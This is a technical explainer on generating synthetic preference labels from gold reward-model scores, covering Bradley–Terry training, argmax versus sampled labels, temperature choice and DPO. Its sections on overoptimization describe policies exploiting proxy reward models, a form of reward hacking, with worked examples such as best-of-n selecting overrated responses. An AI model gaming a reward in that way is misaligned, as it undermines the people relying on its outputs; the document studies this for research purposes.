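# Generating synthetic preference labels from gold reward scores

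## How a gold reward model stands in for human labellers

A preference label records which of two texts somebody liked better. AI developers collect such labels from people and use them to train reward models, neural networks that score a language model's output. A synthetic preference label has the same form, but a program generates it.

Synthetic labels are used mainly in one kind of experiment. Researchers pick a large reward model, called the gold reward model, and treat its scores as the truth. They turn those scores into labels, train a smaller proxy reward model on the labels, and then tune a language model to score well on the proxy. Because the gold reward model is a program, the researchers can run it at any point to check whether the language model is really getting better.

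### Training a reward model on comparisons

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which should be higher for responses that people would like more. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers fit the reward model to human judgements and then train the language model (called the "policy" in this literature) to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

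*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, using rankings from about 40 contractors. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, and the reward model's training set covered some 33,000 prompts. The researchers built the reward model from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model by replacing its last layer, which produces words, with one that outputs a single number.

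Comparisons contain no numbers, so something has to connect scores with choices. The usual connection is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *A* and *B* are two responses to it, *r*(*x*, *A*) is the score of response *A*, and the left-hand side is the probability that a labeller prefers *A* to *B*. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If *A* scores 1 point higher than *B*, the probability is 0.73, and if it scores 3 points higher, the probability is 0.95.

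Training runs the formula backwards, from choices to scores. For one pair, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\big[\,y \log \sigma(\Delta) + (1-y)\log \sigma(-\Delta)\,\big], \qquad \Delta = r_\theta(x,A) - r_\theta(x,B)$$

where θ stands for the reward model's parameters, Δ is the gap between its two scores, log is the natural logarithm, and *y* is the label: 1 if the labeller chose *A*, 0 if the labeller chose *B*. Training adjusts θ to bring down the average loss over all pairs. When *y* is 1 only the first term survives, and the loss is simply −log σ(Δ), the form that most papers print.

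Suppose the model gives *A* a score of 0.3 and *B* a score of 0.5, and the labeller chose *A*. The loss is 0.80. If training moves the scores until *A* leads by 1, the loss falls to 0.31. A model that gives every response the same score has a loss of log 2, or 0.693, which is the baseline for a model that has learned nothing. The formula also works when *y* is a fraction, such as 0.62, which a gold model can supply but human labellers rarely do.

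Both formulas depend only on the difference between the scores. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged. A score of 1.4 therefore means nothing by itself, and Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point by hand, shifting the scores until the contractors' demonstration answers averaged 0. Doubling every score keeps the same winner in each pair but moves the probabilities away from 0.5.

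### Why optimization overshoots

Reward models make mistakes. Those that Ouyang and colleagues tested predicted the choices of their own training labellers about 72% of the time. That may be good enough to tell an ordinary good response from an ordinary bad one, but the mistakes become a problem when somebody searches for the highest-scoring response, because the search also finds responses that the model overrates.

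The simplest such search is best-of-*n*, which draws *n* responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It does not change the policy's parameters, whereas reinforcement learning updates them step by step to make high-scoring responses more likely.

A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes the overshoot easy to see. A policy has three possible responses to a prompt. Two of them are common, with a probability of 0.49 each and true quality of 0.9 and 0.6. The third is rare, with a probability of 0.02 and true quality of only 0.4, but it has some irrelevant feature that the proxy rewards. The proxy scores come out at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. On the two common responses, which make up 98% of the output, the proxy has the order right. Applying best-of-*n* to these numbers gives the following averages:

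| *n* | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 20 | 0.627 | 0.734 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 |

Taking the best of four draws mostly filters out the mediocre response, so quality improves. With a hundred draws, most batches contain the rare bad response, which has the highest proxy score whenever it appears. The proxy score increases with each row of the table.

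This is overoptimization, where further optimizing the proxy score lowers the true score. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy gets better at earning proxy reward even on new prompts, but the proxy reward doesn't quite match the true objective.

The initial rise is common but not guaranteed. In another toy model, from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the true reward climbs from 0.31 to about 0.68 under selection and then falls towards 0.10, as long as the proxy's errors favour rare outputs. When the largest error is on an output that is already common, selection lowers the true reward from the start. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same problem in RLHF, direct preference optimization (which trains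 the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model) and selection among finished responses.

### The synthetic pipeline

Toy models show that a curve can bend. Finding out how soon and how much it bends for real language models takes experiments with a measure of true quality at every point along the curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) got this measure by replacing the human labellers with a reward model.

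1. A policy, which is a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human demonstrations, writes a pair of responses to the same prompt. The prompts are the broad mix of instructions from InstructGPT.
2. The gold reward model scores both responses. For this role the researchers took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT.
3. A rule turns the two scores into a label. Gao and colleagues always marked the higher-scoring response as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons in this way and held out 10% to test the proxies.
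4. The remaining comparisons train proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters in size.
5. The researchers optimize a policy against a proxy, using either best-of-*n* or a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization.
6. The gold model scores the optimized policy's responses.

People contribute only the demonstrations and rankings used to train the gold model. The gold model then generates the preference labels and scores the outputs in the final evaluation.

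To draw a curve, the researchers also needed a scale for how much optimization had taken place. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimized policy's distribution of responses has moved from the initial one. For best-of-*n* it follows directly from *n*, as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. A thousand draws come to about 6 units (nats), and 60,000 draws to about 10. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score over the initial policy closely followed

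$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning respectively. The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly speaking, α sets how fast the gold score climbs at first and β sets how hard the proxy's errors pull it back. The best-of-*n* curve is a parabola. It peaks at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues settled on this form after seeing data for up to 1,000 draws, and only then ran the experiment out to 60,000, so the far end of the curve tested a prediction.

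The researchers also printed some of the responses. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten draws, a small proxy picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From a hundred, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34, a typical overshoot in which the proxy score rises while the gold score falls. But from 30,000 draws it picked a sentence about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The researchers warn that single prompts are noisy, and the smooth curves are averages over many prompts. Still, within the experiment the pothole sentence is a better answer than "A sponge", because "gold" here means that the model's scores define which answer is better.

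### The price of human labels

Gao and colleagues cite cost as their reason for using a gold reward model instead of human labellers. Estimating a preference probability accurately enough to detect the small differences of interest takes many labels, and fitting a scaling law takes a great many of these estimates.

Estimating a win rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 9,600 independent comparisons. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human comparison at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and the price of a label from an AI model at less than a cent. With human labels, one point on one curve would therefore cost at least about $9,600. An experiment of this kind has many points per curve, and a new curve for each proxy size, amount of training data and optimization method.

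The number of responses is another obstacle to using human labellers. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the pipeline with openly available models and drew 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts. Generating these 12.5 million responses and scoring them with both proxy and gold models took roughly 700 hours of computing on A100 GPUs. A human panel could save effort by judging only the winners, but it could not then use the estimator that these studies rely on, which calculates the result for every smaller *n* from a single pool of responses and needs gold scores across the pool.

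Later work has used the same arrangement at larger scale. Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 1.3 billion. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model of up to 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and evaluated their proxies on about a million responses. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) also changed the form of the gold model, using a 32-billion-parameter language model that compares two stories and outputs A or B instead of scores. They trained it on Reddit votes, and its choices matched the votes on 79% of held-out story pairs. Its output is already a preference label, so the researchers only had to discard the pairs for which it gave no answer.

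### Two scores, one label

When a gold model outputs scores, the experimenter has to choose how to convert them into a label. For example, if the model scores response *A* at 1.4 and response *B* at 0.9, those scores alone do not determine the value of *y*, the label used in the loss function.

Suppose the gold reward model scores response *A* at 1.4 and response *B* at 0.9. The obvious choice is an argmax label, which makes *A* the winner because its score is higher. An experimenter who wants the labels to behave like human choices might instead use a sampled label, drawing the winner at random with *A* winning 62% of the time, the probability the Bradley–Terry model gives for a gap of 0.5. With a soft label, the proxy is trained on the probability 0.62 directly. To imitate careless or disagreeing labellers, the experimenter can reverse argmax labels at a fixed flip rate, such as a quarter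 of the time. Finally, the experimenter may consider the two scores too close to call and label the pair a tie.

The rules differ most in how they treat the margin, the size of the gap between the two scores. The table compares the pair above with a second pair whose scores differ by 3, again with *A* scoring higher.

| Labelling rule | *y* when the margin is 0.5 | *y* when the margin is 3 |
|---|---|---|
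| Argmax | 1 | 1 |
| Sampled | 1 with probability 0.62, otherwise 0 | 1 with probability 0.95, otherwise 0 |
| Soft | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Argmax with a flip rate of 25% | 1 with probability 0.75, otherwise 0 | 1 with probability 0.75, otherwise 0 |
| Argmax, with margins under 0.6 as ties | 0.5, or no label because the pair is dropped | 1 |

The entries for sampled and soft labels use the gold scores unchanged, but an experimenter can first divide the margin by a number called the temperature, *T*. At *T* = 0.1, the first pair's probability rises from 0.62 to 0.99, and sampling is nearly the same as argmax. At *T* = 10, the probability falls to 0.51, and a sampled label is close to a coin flip.

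Aouad and colleagues labelled the same 300,000 pairs twice with the same gold model, once by argmax and once by sampling at *T* = 1, and the two labels differed for 33.6% of the pairs.

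## Always preferring the higher-scoring response

The argmax rule uses only the order of the two gold scores, and exact ties need a separate rule. The process is deterministic, so labelling the same pairs twice gives the same dataset.

Gao and colleagues say in a one-line footnote that they chose this rule because sampled labels, which they also tried, gave noisier results. The footnote gives no figures. Sampling adds noise because when two responses' scores differ by only 0.1, a sampled label favours the worse one nearly half the time. An argmax label always has the order right, so each comparison probably gives the proxy more information about the gold ranking.

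### Miscalibrated labels and the repair

A model's probabilities are calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Training on argmax labels makes a proxy poorly calibrated. If 1,000 pairs each have a margin of 0.1, the Bradley–Terry model gives the higher-scoring response in each pair a 0.525 probability of being preferred. Sampled labels would favour that response in about 525 pairs, but argmax labels favour it in all 1,000. A proxy trained on the argmax labels therefore learns to give probabilities near 1 where the gold model's are close to 0.5.

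Gao and colleagues corrected for this after the experiments. They multiplied each proxy's scores by a constant *c*, chosen to minimize the average cross-entropy loss on a validation set of soft labels. If the proxy has a gap of 4 where the gold model has a gap of 1, *c* = 0.25 gives exactly the right probability. But the same proxy may also have a gap of 4 where the gold gap is 0.1, and that pair would need *c* = 0.025. A single multiplier cannot be right for both pairs. It reduces the proxy's average overconfidence but does not change the relative sizes of its gaps.

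Rescaling makes no difference to best-of-*n*, because the same response still has the highest score. Gao and colleagues thought it probably made no difference to reinforcement learning either. Their optimizer, Adam, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a constant factor in the loss cancels out. This argument holds only if the reward is the whole objective. That was true of nearly all their runs, which had no KL penalty for moving away from the initial policy. With a penalty, doubling the reward would have the same effect as halving the penalty.

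### Order without distance

Suppose three responses to one prompt, *A*, *B* and *C*, have gold scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.0. The argmax labels are *A* over *B*, *B* over *C* and *A* over *C*. These labels don't show that *A* beats *B* by 0.1 but beats *C* by 2.0. The table compares the gold scores with two other sets of scores in the same order.

| Scores of *A*, *B*, *C* | P(*A* over *B*) | P(*B* over *C*) | P(*A* over *C*) | Average loss on argmax labels |
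|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.9, 0.0 (gold) | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.304 |
| 2.0, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.304 |
| 2.0, 1.0, 0.0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.251 |

In the second row, *B* scores almost as low as *C*, whereas its gold score is almost as high as *A*'s. Both sets of scores give the same argmax labels. These labels even fit the evenly spaced scores in the third row slightly better than they fit the gold scores that generated them. More generally, applying any strictly increasing transformation to the gold scores leaves every label unchanged. The transformation can differ between prompts because each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt.

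Economists call information about order "ordinal" and information about the size of differences "cardinal". Sampled labels can carry cardinal information. If *A* beats *B* in a fraction *p* of a very large number of draws, inverting the Bradley–Terry formula gives the gap between their scores, *T* log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version for agents that act over many steps, where a labeller compares stretches of behaviour by their total reward. With Boltzmann noise, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a temperature, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of everything that can happen. Noiseless comparisons never determine the reward's scale, and in some environments they can't distinguish a reward function from any increasing transformation of it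 that keeps zero at zero. Noisy labels are therefore more informative, at least with unlimited comparisons.

That result depends on the strong assumptions that every pair is labelled repeatedly and that the noise has exactly the assumed form. Skalse and colleagues note that many other kinds of noise give no information about magnitudes. Flipping a quarter of all labels regardless of margin is an example.

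*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which ordinal labels can lead to the wrong decision. An agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing, where a loss is worth −10. If a win is worth 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If a win is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average and the agent should play safe. In both cases, noiseless comparisons of the outcomes rank the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss, so a learner couldn't determine whether to gamble even with infinitely many of these labels.

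Sampled labels would settle the question in principle. At *T* = 1, they would rank the safe outcome above the win about 1.7 times in 100,000 if the win's reward is 11, and about 12 times in 100,000 if it is 9. Detecting that difference would require a very large dataset.

### Score gaps without a limit

Argmax labels also don't determine the overall scale of the proxy's scores, and the usual loss function pushes that scale upwards. Multiplying the gold scores in the table by 10 lowers the average loss from 0.304 to 0.104, and multiplying them by 100 lowers it to about 0.00002.

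The reason is short enough to derive. The loss for one pair is −log σ(Δ), where Δ is now the winner's score minus the loser's. Its slope is

$$\frac{d}{d\Delta}\big[-\log\sigma(\Delta)\big] = -\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}} < 0$$

The slope is negative at every finite gap, so a wider gap always means a lower loss. Suppose the proxy orders every training pair correctly (statisticians call such data separable). Multiplying all its scores by some *c* > 1 then widens every gap and lowers the loss on every pair. No finite scores minimize the loss, which approaches zero as *c* grows but never reaches it.

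With a soft label *p*, the slope becomes σ(Δ) − *p*, which is zero at the finite gap log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). That gap goes to infinity as *p* approaches 1.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that, in general, the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the label probabilities and the model's probabilities. Training therefore pulls the model towards the label probabilities. Under the argmax rule these are all 0 or 1, which no finite scores can produce. A classical condition cited in *ResponseRank* (2025) leads to the same conclusion. For a fixed set of items, the data determine the scores (up to an added constant) if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. Argmax labels don't meet this condition, because the best response never loses and so no chain can reach it.

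How fast do the scores grow? Training a reward model is logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, and Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what gradient descent does in logistic regression when the data are separable. After *t* steps the weights are approximately

$$w(t) \approx \hat{w}\,\log t$$

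where *ŵ* is the maximum-margin solution, the smallest set of weights that gives every pair a gap of at least 1. The growth is slow. Going from a thousand steps to a million roughly doubles the scores. For the three responses above, if each has its own adjustable score, *ŵ* is 1, 0 and −1. The scores end up evenly spaced, with no trace of the gold margins.

The theorem covers linear models, so it applies directly to a proxy only if its last layer is the only part being trained. Soudry and colleagues also warn that Adam changes the direction in which the weights grow. A proxy that cannot get every pair right may have a finite minimum after all. For a proxy that can, something other than the labels has to stop the growth, and in practice that is the length of training or a penalty on large values. Adding (λ/2)Δ² to the loss for a single pair, for example, gives these best gaps:

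| Penalty λ | Best gap |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 3.4 |
| 0.001 | 5.2 |

These numbers are the same whether the gold margin was 0.1 or 2.0. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) limits the gap in a more elaborate way, with a KL term in the training objective that guarantees that the optimum is finite.

Scores can grow larger without changing the ranking. When Gao and colleagues trained proxies for four passes over the same data instead of one, the gold score after optimization did not change, whereas four times as much fresh data improved it substantially. We would expect this if the extra passes mostly scaled up the scores.

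### The same problem without a reward model

In direct preference optimization (DPO), the policy's own probabilities play the part of the reward, so runaway gaps affect the policy directly. If π is the trained policy, π₀ the initial one and τ the strength of the KL penalty, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\tau}\right)$$

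Suppose *A* and *B* are the only responses, they start out equally likely, and *A*'s reward is higher by 2. With τ = 1 the optimal policy still produces *B* 12% of the time, and with τ = 4 it produces *B* 38% of the time. The larger τ is a stronger penalty, so it keeps the policy closer to where it began, as intended.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) considers the case where *A* always beats *B*. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is then infinite, and the optimal policy gives *B* zero probability however large the KL penalty's coefficient τ is.

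This can happen with noisy labels too. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that a response that wins 80% of the time can easily win every comparison in a small sample, and a pair with a single label always looks deterministic. Sampling more labels for the same pair would eventually produce a disagreement and make the gap finite again, whereas more argmax labels would always agree. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think that ordinary RLHF suffers less because its reward models are underfitted in practice, which keeps their gaps finite.

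*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to a whole dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own parameter. In this setting, minimizing the DPO loss always drives the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's to infinity. A stronger penalty slows this growth but does not prevent it.

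The loss can also fall without the winner becoming more likely. Suppose two responses each start with a probability of 0.1, and the winner drops to 0.001 while the loser drops to one in a billion. The ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's has grown a millionfold, so the loss is lower. The probability they lost goes to other responses, possibly ones that appear nowhere in the training data.

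Fisch and colleagues propose training the policy to match the reward gap using a squared error, which has its minimum at a finite value. In their summarization experiments, the gaps came from a reward model trained on the preference labels. The method, particularly in a more cautious variant, performed about as well as DPO on unbiased data. It outperformed DPO when they skewed the data so that a summary's length helped to predict its label.

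### Where the missing magnitudes matter

For best-of-*n* on a single prompt, a proxy needs only the right order. Any increasing transformation of its scores selects the same response.

Even so, argmax labels can affect which order the proxy learns. The loss treats a mistake the same whether the pair's margin is 0.1 or 2.0, so a proxy too small to get every pair right doesn't prioritize pairs with large margins. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) calls binary labels "unnecessarily restrictive" when the exact reward gap is available with almost no extra work, and weights each pair's loss by the gap instead. In an overoptimization experiment, the restriction serves a purpose because the labels stand in for human choices, which don't include a gap.

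Policy-gradient training, the kind of reinforcement learning used in RLHF, does depend on the size of the score gaps. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) links its speed to the reward variance, which is half the average squared score gap between two responses drawn from the policy. The paper proves that as this variance shrinks, the time needed to improve the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance. Training can therefore be arbitrarily slow even when the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

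The three responses from earlier show how much the spacing can matter. Suppose a policy produces *A* and *B* 49.5% of the time each and *C* 1% of the time. The variance is 0.04 under the gold scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.0, but 0.90 under scores of 2.0, 0.1 and 0.0. Both sets fit the argmax labels equally well, and both span the same range, so rescaling would not remove the difference.

Distorted gaps may sometimes help training. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that a proxy could train a policy better than the true reward did if the proxy induced higher variance. An argmax-trained proxy that exaggerates the small difference between *A* and *B* might therefore speed up learning. But the experimenter loses control over this effect, because the gold model no longer sets the size of the gaps.

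Magnitudes also matter when a policy can't do its best on every prompt at once. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares a model that corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt with a model that makes small improvements on two others. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, although the medical correction is worth 100 units and the other improvements are worth 0.2 each. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that uses only ordinal labels can always choose the better model.

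Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, reach a similar result for unlimited, noiseless comparisons. They treat a language model as a fixed set of strategies learned in pretraining, and later training as choosing which strategy to use for each prompt. When the model cannot tell all its prompts apart, ordinal labels can leave it worse than the best achievable model by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies. They extend the impossibility result to one form of Bradley–Terry noise, so sampling the labels does not solve the problem in every setting.

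Finally, magnitudes matter when comparing two reward scales. Gao and colleagues treat the proxy score as predicted reward and the gold score as actual reward, so the gap between them measures how far the policy has exploited the proxy. With argmax labels, the proxy score in that comparison depends on how long the proxy trained and on the multiplier *c* fitted afterwards.

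## Sampling labels from the Bradley–Terry model and choosing the temperature

Argmax labels record only which response has the higher gold score. Sampled labels also carry some information about the margin, because the lower-scoring response wins more often when the scores are close. How often it wins depends on the temperature, *T*, and the effect of a given *T* depends on how widely the gold scores are spread.

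### The procedure

Labelling one pair of responses, *A* and *B*, takes four steps:

1. Subtract the gold scores to get the gap, *d* = *r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*).
2. Divide the gap by *T*.
3. Apply the sigmoid to get the probability that *A* wins, *p* = σ(*d*/*T*).
4. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below *p*, mark *A* as preferred. Otherwise mark *B*.

At *T* = 0.5, the earlier scores of 1.4 and 0.9 give a scaled gap of 1 and a *p* of 0.73, so *A* wins if the random number is 0.41 and *B* wins if it is 0.80. A second run may label the same pair differently, so the experimenter has to save the labels or the random seed to reproduce the dataset.

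The probability that the better response wins depends only on the reward gap divided by *T*. The better response wins 73% of the time if the gap equals *T*, 95% if it is 3*T*, and more than 99% if it is 5*T*. As *T* approaches 0, sampling approaches the argmax rule, with a coin flip for exact ties. As *T* grows, every label approaches a coin flip. Doubling *T* halves every scaled gap, so a response that won 90% of the time now wins 75%.

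Papers define β in two opposite ways, so its values can't be compared between papers without checking the definition. Aouad and colleagues divide the gap by β, so a larger β makes the labels noisier, while Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, multiply the gap by β, so a larger β makes them less noisy. For a gap of 1, β = 10 gives a 52% chance of a correct label under the first convention and 99.995% under the second.

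The formula can also be read as a model of how annotators choose. Sun and colleagues suppose that every response has a fixed true value, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the annotator picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal), the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists a logistic scale of 1 among the assumptions needed to recover the usual formula. Temperature relaxes that assumption by setting the scale of the annotators' noise to *T*, in the same units as the gold scores, which gives the noise a standard deviation of about 1.8*T*.

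### Temperature depends on the scale of the scores

If we multiply all the gold scores and *T* by 10, every probability stays the same. So knowing that a dataset's labels were sampled at *T* = 1 is informative only if we also know how large the gaps between gold scores are. In the theoretical model of Aouad and colleagues, the gain that sampled labels can guarantee, measured in standard deviations of the gold score, depends on the temperature only through the ratio of the temperature to that standard deviation.

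Some gold models' scores have a meaningful unit. Lambert describes the Bradley–Terry model as giving each response a positive strength, *e* to the power *r*, where *r* is its score. The odds of one response beating another are the ratio of their strengths. Maximum-likelihood training fits the scores to the odds in the training labels, so if annotators chose one kind of response over another 73% of the time, the fitted score gap should be about 1. Sampling from such a model at *T* = 1 imitates the annotators whose labels it was trained on, provided the model is well calibrated. If overtraining has inflated the gaps, the labels sampled at *T* = 1 are less noisy than the annotators' labels.

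Other gold models have no such unit. The scale of a model trained on argmax labels depends on when training stopped, and a hand-written reward has whatever scale its author found convenient. The benchmark rewards in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) are an extreme case. One traffic reward is the average speed of the vehicles, while a reward for insulin dosing falls to −10<sup>13</sup> if the simulated patient dies. No single temperature could produce a sensible amount of label noise for both rewards.

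### A worked example

Suppose the gold scores of two responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1. Their gap *d* has variance 2, or a standard deviation of 1.41. The rate at which a sampled label matches the argmax label is the average of σ(|*d*|/*T*) over all such pairs. The rate at which two independently sampled labels for the same pair match each other is the average of *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

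| *T* | Sampled label matches argmax | Two sampled labels match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 76.0% |
| 1 | 72.5% | 63.7% |
| 2 | 63.1% | 55.1% |

At the default temperature, *T* = 1, more than a quarter of the labels favour the response with the lower gold score. This happens because the noise has a standard deviation of 1.8, which is larger than that of the gold-score gaps.

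Sun and colleagues work through the same example but report 67.5% instead of the table's 72.5%. They correctly derive a variance of 2 for the gap, but 67.5% is the result for a variance of 1.

Wrong labels are more common on pairs with narrow margins. At *T* = 1 their average margin is 0.73, compared with 1.28 for the correct ones. Flipping labels at random at a fixed rate would produce errors equally often on wide and narrow margins.

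We can also estimate the spread of the reward gaps from how often sampled and argmax labels differ. In Aouad and colleagues' main dataset, they differed for 33.6% of pairs. If the gaps followed a normal distribution, their standard deviation would have been about 0.9 times the temperature.

Experimenters often standardize gold scores over the whole dataset, but they usually compare responses to the same prompt, and these tend to have similar scores. If half of the total variance of 1 comes from differences between prompts, the gap between two responses to one prompt has variance 1 instead of 2. At *T* = 1, a sampled label then matches the argmax label 67.5% of the time instead of 72.5%, and two labels sampled for the same pair agree 58.7% of the time instead of 63.7%.

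Sun and colleagues prove that, if scores are normally distributed, the average score gap between responses to different prompts is at least as large as the average gap between responses to the same prompt. They also measured same-prompt gaps in practice by generating ten responses to each prompt and pairing the two in the middle of the ranking. The average gap in these pairs was similar to the gap between two responses picked at random.

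Standardizing over all prompts has a second problem if the gold model learned only from comparisons within prompts. Those comparisons leave an arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, and these constants contribute to the standard deviation that the scores are divided by. Dividing by the standard deviation of the score gaps in the pairs to be labelled avoids both problems.

### Ways to set the temperature

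The simplest choice is to use the gold scores unchanged and set *T* = 1. This is reasonable for scores from a calibrated Bradley–Terry model, for the reasons above, but hard to justify for scores from any other source.

Another option is to fix the noise level and solve for the temperature. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues needed labels for imagined sequences of events, so they fitted a model to the noiseless ranking of simulated runs under the true reward. A noiseless ranking doesn't determine a scale, so they rescaled the model until the mean preference probability was 0.9, to make the noise comparable across rewards with very different ranges. In the worked example, an average probability of 0.9 for the better response corresponds to *T* ≈ 0.27.

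*ResponseRank* has a similar aim but uses a less formal method. It samples simulated choices with a "choice temperature" and adjusts the parameters by hand until about 8% of the labels are wrong. That error rate would correspond to *T* ≈ 0.21 in the worked example.

If the labels should resemble human ones, the natural target is inter-annotator agreement. Two people labelling the same pair are like two independent draws, so the experimenter raises *T* until two sampled labels match as often as two people do. The match rate always falls as *T* rises, so a simple search finds the right value. For example, an agreement rate of 70% would give *T* ≈ 0.7.

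Human agreement rates should be compared with the table's column for agreement between two sampled labels, because both members of a human pair are noisy. The *argmax* label is not noisy, so tuning *T* until 70% of sampled labels match it would produce simulated annotators who agree with each other only about 61% of the time.

For the same gold scores, these targets give temperatures that differ by a factor of more than three. Readers can't tell the noise level from *T* alone, so it is better to report the share of sampled labels that disagree with argmax.

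### Simulated annotators at six noise levels

Sun and colleagues ran the most systematic test of the temperature. They took prompts from Anthropic's public Harmless and Helpful datasets and used open-source gold reward models as annotators. Three base language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and a fine-tuned version of each, wrote the responses. The researchers chose gap-dependent noise over random flips because they considered it more realistic, citing psychological work in which people find similar options harder to tell apart.

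They labelled 40,000 pairs at each of six noise levels. The table converts their β to *T* and compares their reported error rates with those the worked example predicts.

| β | *T* | Wrong labels, Harmless | Wrong labels, Helpful | Predicted by the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 37% | 38% | 37% |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 33% | 34% | 33% |
| 1 | 1 | 28% | 30% | 27% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 14% | 14% | 12% |
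| 5 | 0.2 | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 5% | 5% | 4% |

The match is close, so the gold scores within a prompt probably had a standard deviation near 1. The real error rates are slightly higher at low temperatures, where only pairs with very close scores are mislabeled, so the real data seem to contain somewhat more of these pairs than a normal distribution would.

The comparison tested which of two training losses works better with such labels, the Bradley–Terry loss or an ordinary classification loss. The classification loss splits each pair, making the winner an example of class 1 and the loser an example of class 0, so the classifier is trained without information about which responses were paired. Its log-odds then serve as the reward. Roughly, the classifier estimates how often a response beats a random opponent, whereas a model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss estimates how often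 it beats a particular one.

Each proxy was a small model that computed a score from a fixed numerical summary of the text, produced by a 2-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained a three-layer network with each loss, and a set of decision trees with the classification loss. They evaluated every proxy by the gold score of its best-of-500 choices on about 2,300 test prompts, and repeated each run with five random seeds.

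Models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss did better than the classification models when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. As the error rate rose, the classification models' performance fell less, and they overtook the Bradley–Terry models. At *T* = 1, the classification models also did better for every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 labels.

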